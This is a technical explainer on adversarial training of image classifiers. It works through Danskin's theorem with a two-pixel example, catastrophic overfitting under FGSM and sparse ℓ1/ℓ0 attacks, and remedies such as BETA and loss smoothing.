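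The two-pixel example suggests one reason. From θ = (1, 0), a step of 0.1 against the first vertex's gradient raises g from 1 to 1.3. At the new weights, (0.9, 0.2), the second vertex is the only maximizer. A step of 0.1 against its gradient, (1, 2), takes θ to (0.8, 0), where g = 0.8. The second step corrected the first because the new attack found the perturbation that the first step had made worse. Two steps along the good direction, (1, 0), would also have lowered g to 0.8.

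This happens because the function g in the example is convex in θ, and Danskin's theorem has a stronger form for convex losses. In that form, as stated in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), the subgradients of g (the slopes of the planes that touch its graph from below) are exactly the weighted averages of the maximizers' gradients. A step against a subgradient may raise the loss, but a short enough one brings θ closer to a minimum. In the example, the squared distance from the minimum at (0, 0) goes from 1 to 1 − 2η + 5η², which is smaller for any η below 0.4.

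Deep networks are not convex in their weights, so they have no such guarantee. The correction also depends on moderate step sizes. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which the classifier and attacker take turns, each choosing the best response to the other's last move. The paper proves that this procedure may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust.

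### When the attack misses the maximum

A different problem arises if training uses a perturbation that is not a maximizer, because Danskin's theorem does not cover such a point. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply, because PGD does not solve the inner problem exactly.

Liang and colleagues discuss a more general version of the theorem that covers non-smooth networks. It requires at least one optimal perturbation to produce a valid subgradient of g, and they show that a suboptimal one can give a zero direction, which stops training. The two-pixel example has such a point at δ = 0, where the gradient Aδ is (0, 0). An attack that failed to leave the original image would produce no update, although g is 1 and could be lower. (The general version does not rescue the corollary, since a valid subgradient need not give a descent direction.)

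Training on a near-maximizer can also raise g. At θ = (1, −s), suppose the attack returns the second vertex, whose loss is only 4s below the maximum. A step against its gradient takes θ to (1 − η, −s − 2η) and raises g to 1 + 2s + 3η for every positive η up to 1. A step against the true maximizer's gradient does not raise g for η up to 4s/3.

The two faults need different remedies. A stronger attack will find a better perturbation but won't help if several exact maximizers have conflicting gradients. Combining gradients resolves that conflict, but only among the perturbations the attack found. When two perturbations have nearly equal losses, the distinction matters much less in practice, because an attack that returns a slightly suboptimal point produces almost the same bad step as one that returns one of two tied points.

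### Does training on one kind of perturbation leave others undefended?

At a fixed θ, an exact search finds the maximal loss g(θ), which is an upper bound on the loss of every permitted perturbation, sparse or dense. Once training has made g(θ) low enough, none of these perturbations can cause a misclassification, even if the attack returned only sparse maximizers during training.

The concern is justified when the search can reach only some of the perturbations. In the two-pixel example, suppose the attack changes only the first pixel. At first it finds the true maximum loss of 1. One step with η = 0.2 takes θ to (0.8, 0.4), where the largest loss this attack can find is 0. Training appears to have succeeded, but changing the second pixel now gives a loss of 1.6. The restricted attack never finds that loss, whereas training with an unrestricted attack would find it and correct the weights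 at the next step.

Something similar happens with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full ℓ∞ budget in a single step. Mądry and colleagues observed that it produces a very restricted set of adversarial examples, to which a network can overfit. A network that does so has no robustness against PGD. At small budgets, the loss is often close to linear and FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD, so training with it is reasonable.

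Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, describe the sudden form of this failure, catastrophic overfitting, in which a model loses its robustness within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). Adding a random step to FGSM did not prevent it. In a CIFAR-10 example from Cevher's slides, the network at the end of FGSM training classified 94.22% of images correctly under FGSM, more than the 75.43% it classified correctly without any attack. Under ten-step PGD it classified 1.49% correctly, and under APGD none. An earlier checkpoint from the same training run had 41.56% accuracy under APGD, so the network lost robustness it had already gained.

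The same slides compare PGD training with BETA ("best targeted attack"). For each wrong class, BETA looks for the perturbation with the largest margin in favour of that class. It then keeps the perturbation with the largest margin overall and trains on the cross-entropy there. This avoids perturbations that have a high cross-entropy but do not fool the classifier. For each network, the strongest of the listed attacks gives the following accuracies in percent.

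| Training | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| Ten-step BETA | 44.32 | 44.12 |

The choice of perturbation made little difference to the best checkpoint, but it prevented most of the later decline. BETA also runs a separate search for each wrong class, so extra computation could account for part of the benefit.

Mądry and colleagues' results on handwritten digits are evidence against a strong form of the concern. They trained with one 40-step search per image, from a new random start each time the image came up. They saw no benefit in several restarts per batch, since training returns to each image over many epochs. The finished network had 93.2% accuracy against a single search of the same kind, and 89.3% against 20 restarts of 100 steps. Training on one maximizer at a time therefore protected most images against the many others such a search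 can reach. However, the attacks were similar to the one used in training, and all used an ℓ∞ budget.

Under the ℓ1 norm, Croce and Hein found catastrophic overfitting even when they trained networks against SLIDE, a multi-step attack that changes a fixed share of the coordinates at each step. Training with ℓ1-APGD, which adapts the number of coordinates during the search, avoided the problem. These results fit the restricted-search explanation. So does a finding cited by Zhong and Liu that dense perturbations can fool models that SLIDE fails to fool.

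The comparison doesn't isolate sparsity, because APGD also uses the exact projection onto the permitted set and adjusts its step size. A cleaner experiment would train two networks with the same ℓ1 attack, except that the attack would change a fixed number of coordinates for one network and a variable number for the other, then test both against sparse and dense attacks. It is still plausible that sparse updates are connected to catastrophic overfitting, because ℓ1 training seems more prone to it than ℓ2 or ℓ∞ training, and the usual ℓ1 attacks, unlike the usual ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, change only some coordinates at each step.

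Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, study a related problem under the ℓ0 limit, which restricts the number of pixels changed but not the sum of the changes. They attribute catastrophic overfitting to one-step attacks that choose suboptimal pixel locations, so the problem is that the attack fails to find a maximum, not that several maxima are tied. They also find that the adversarial loss is more rugged under ℓ0 than under ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞, which makes the overfitting worse.

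Their remedy smooths the loss in two ways. Soft labels give the wrong classes a small share of the target probability, and a trade-off loss balances performance on original and attacked images. With both, one-step training avoided catastrophic overfitting and came closer to multi-step training. The result may not carry over to ℓ1 balls, where the loss is less rugged and the permitted set is convex. Smoothing could still help, because it can reduce the constant L in the earlier bound, which would make gradients at different ℓ1 maximizers less likely to conflict.
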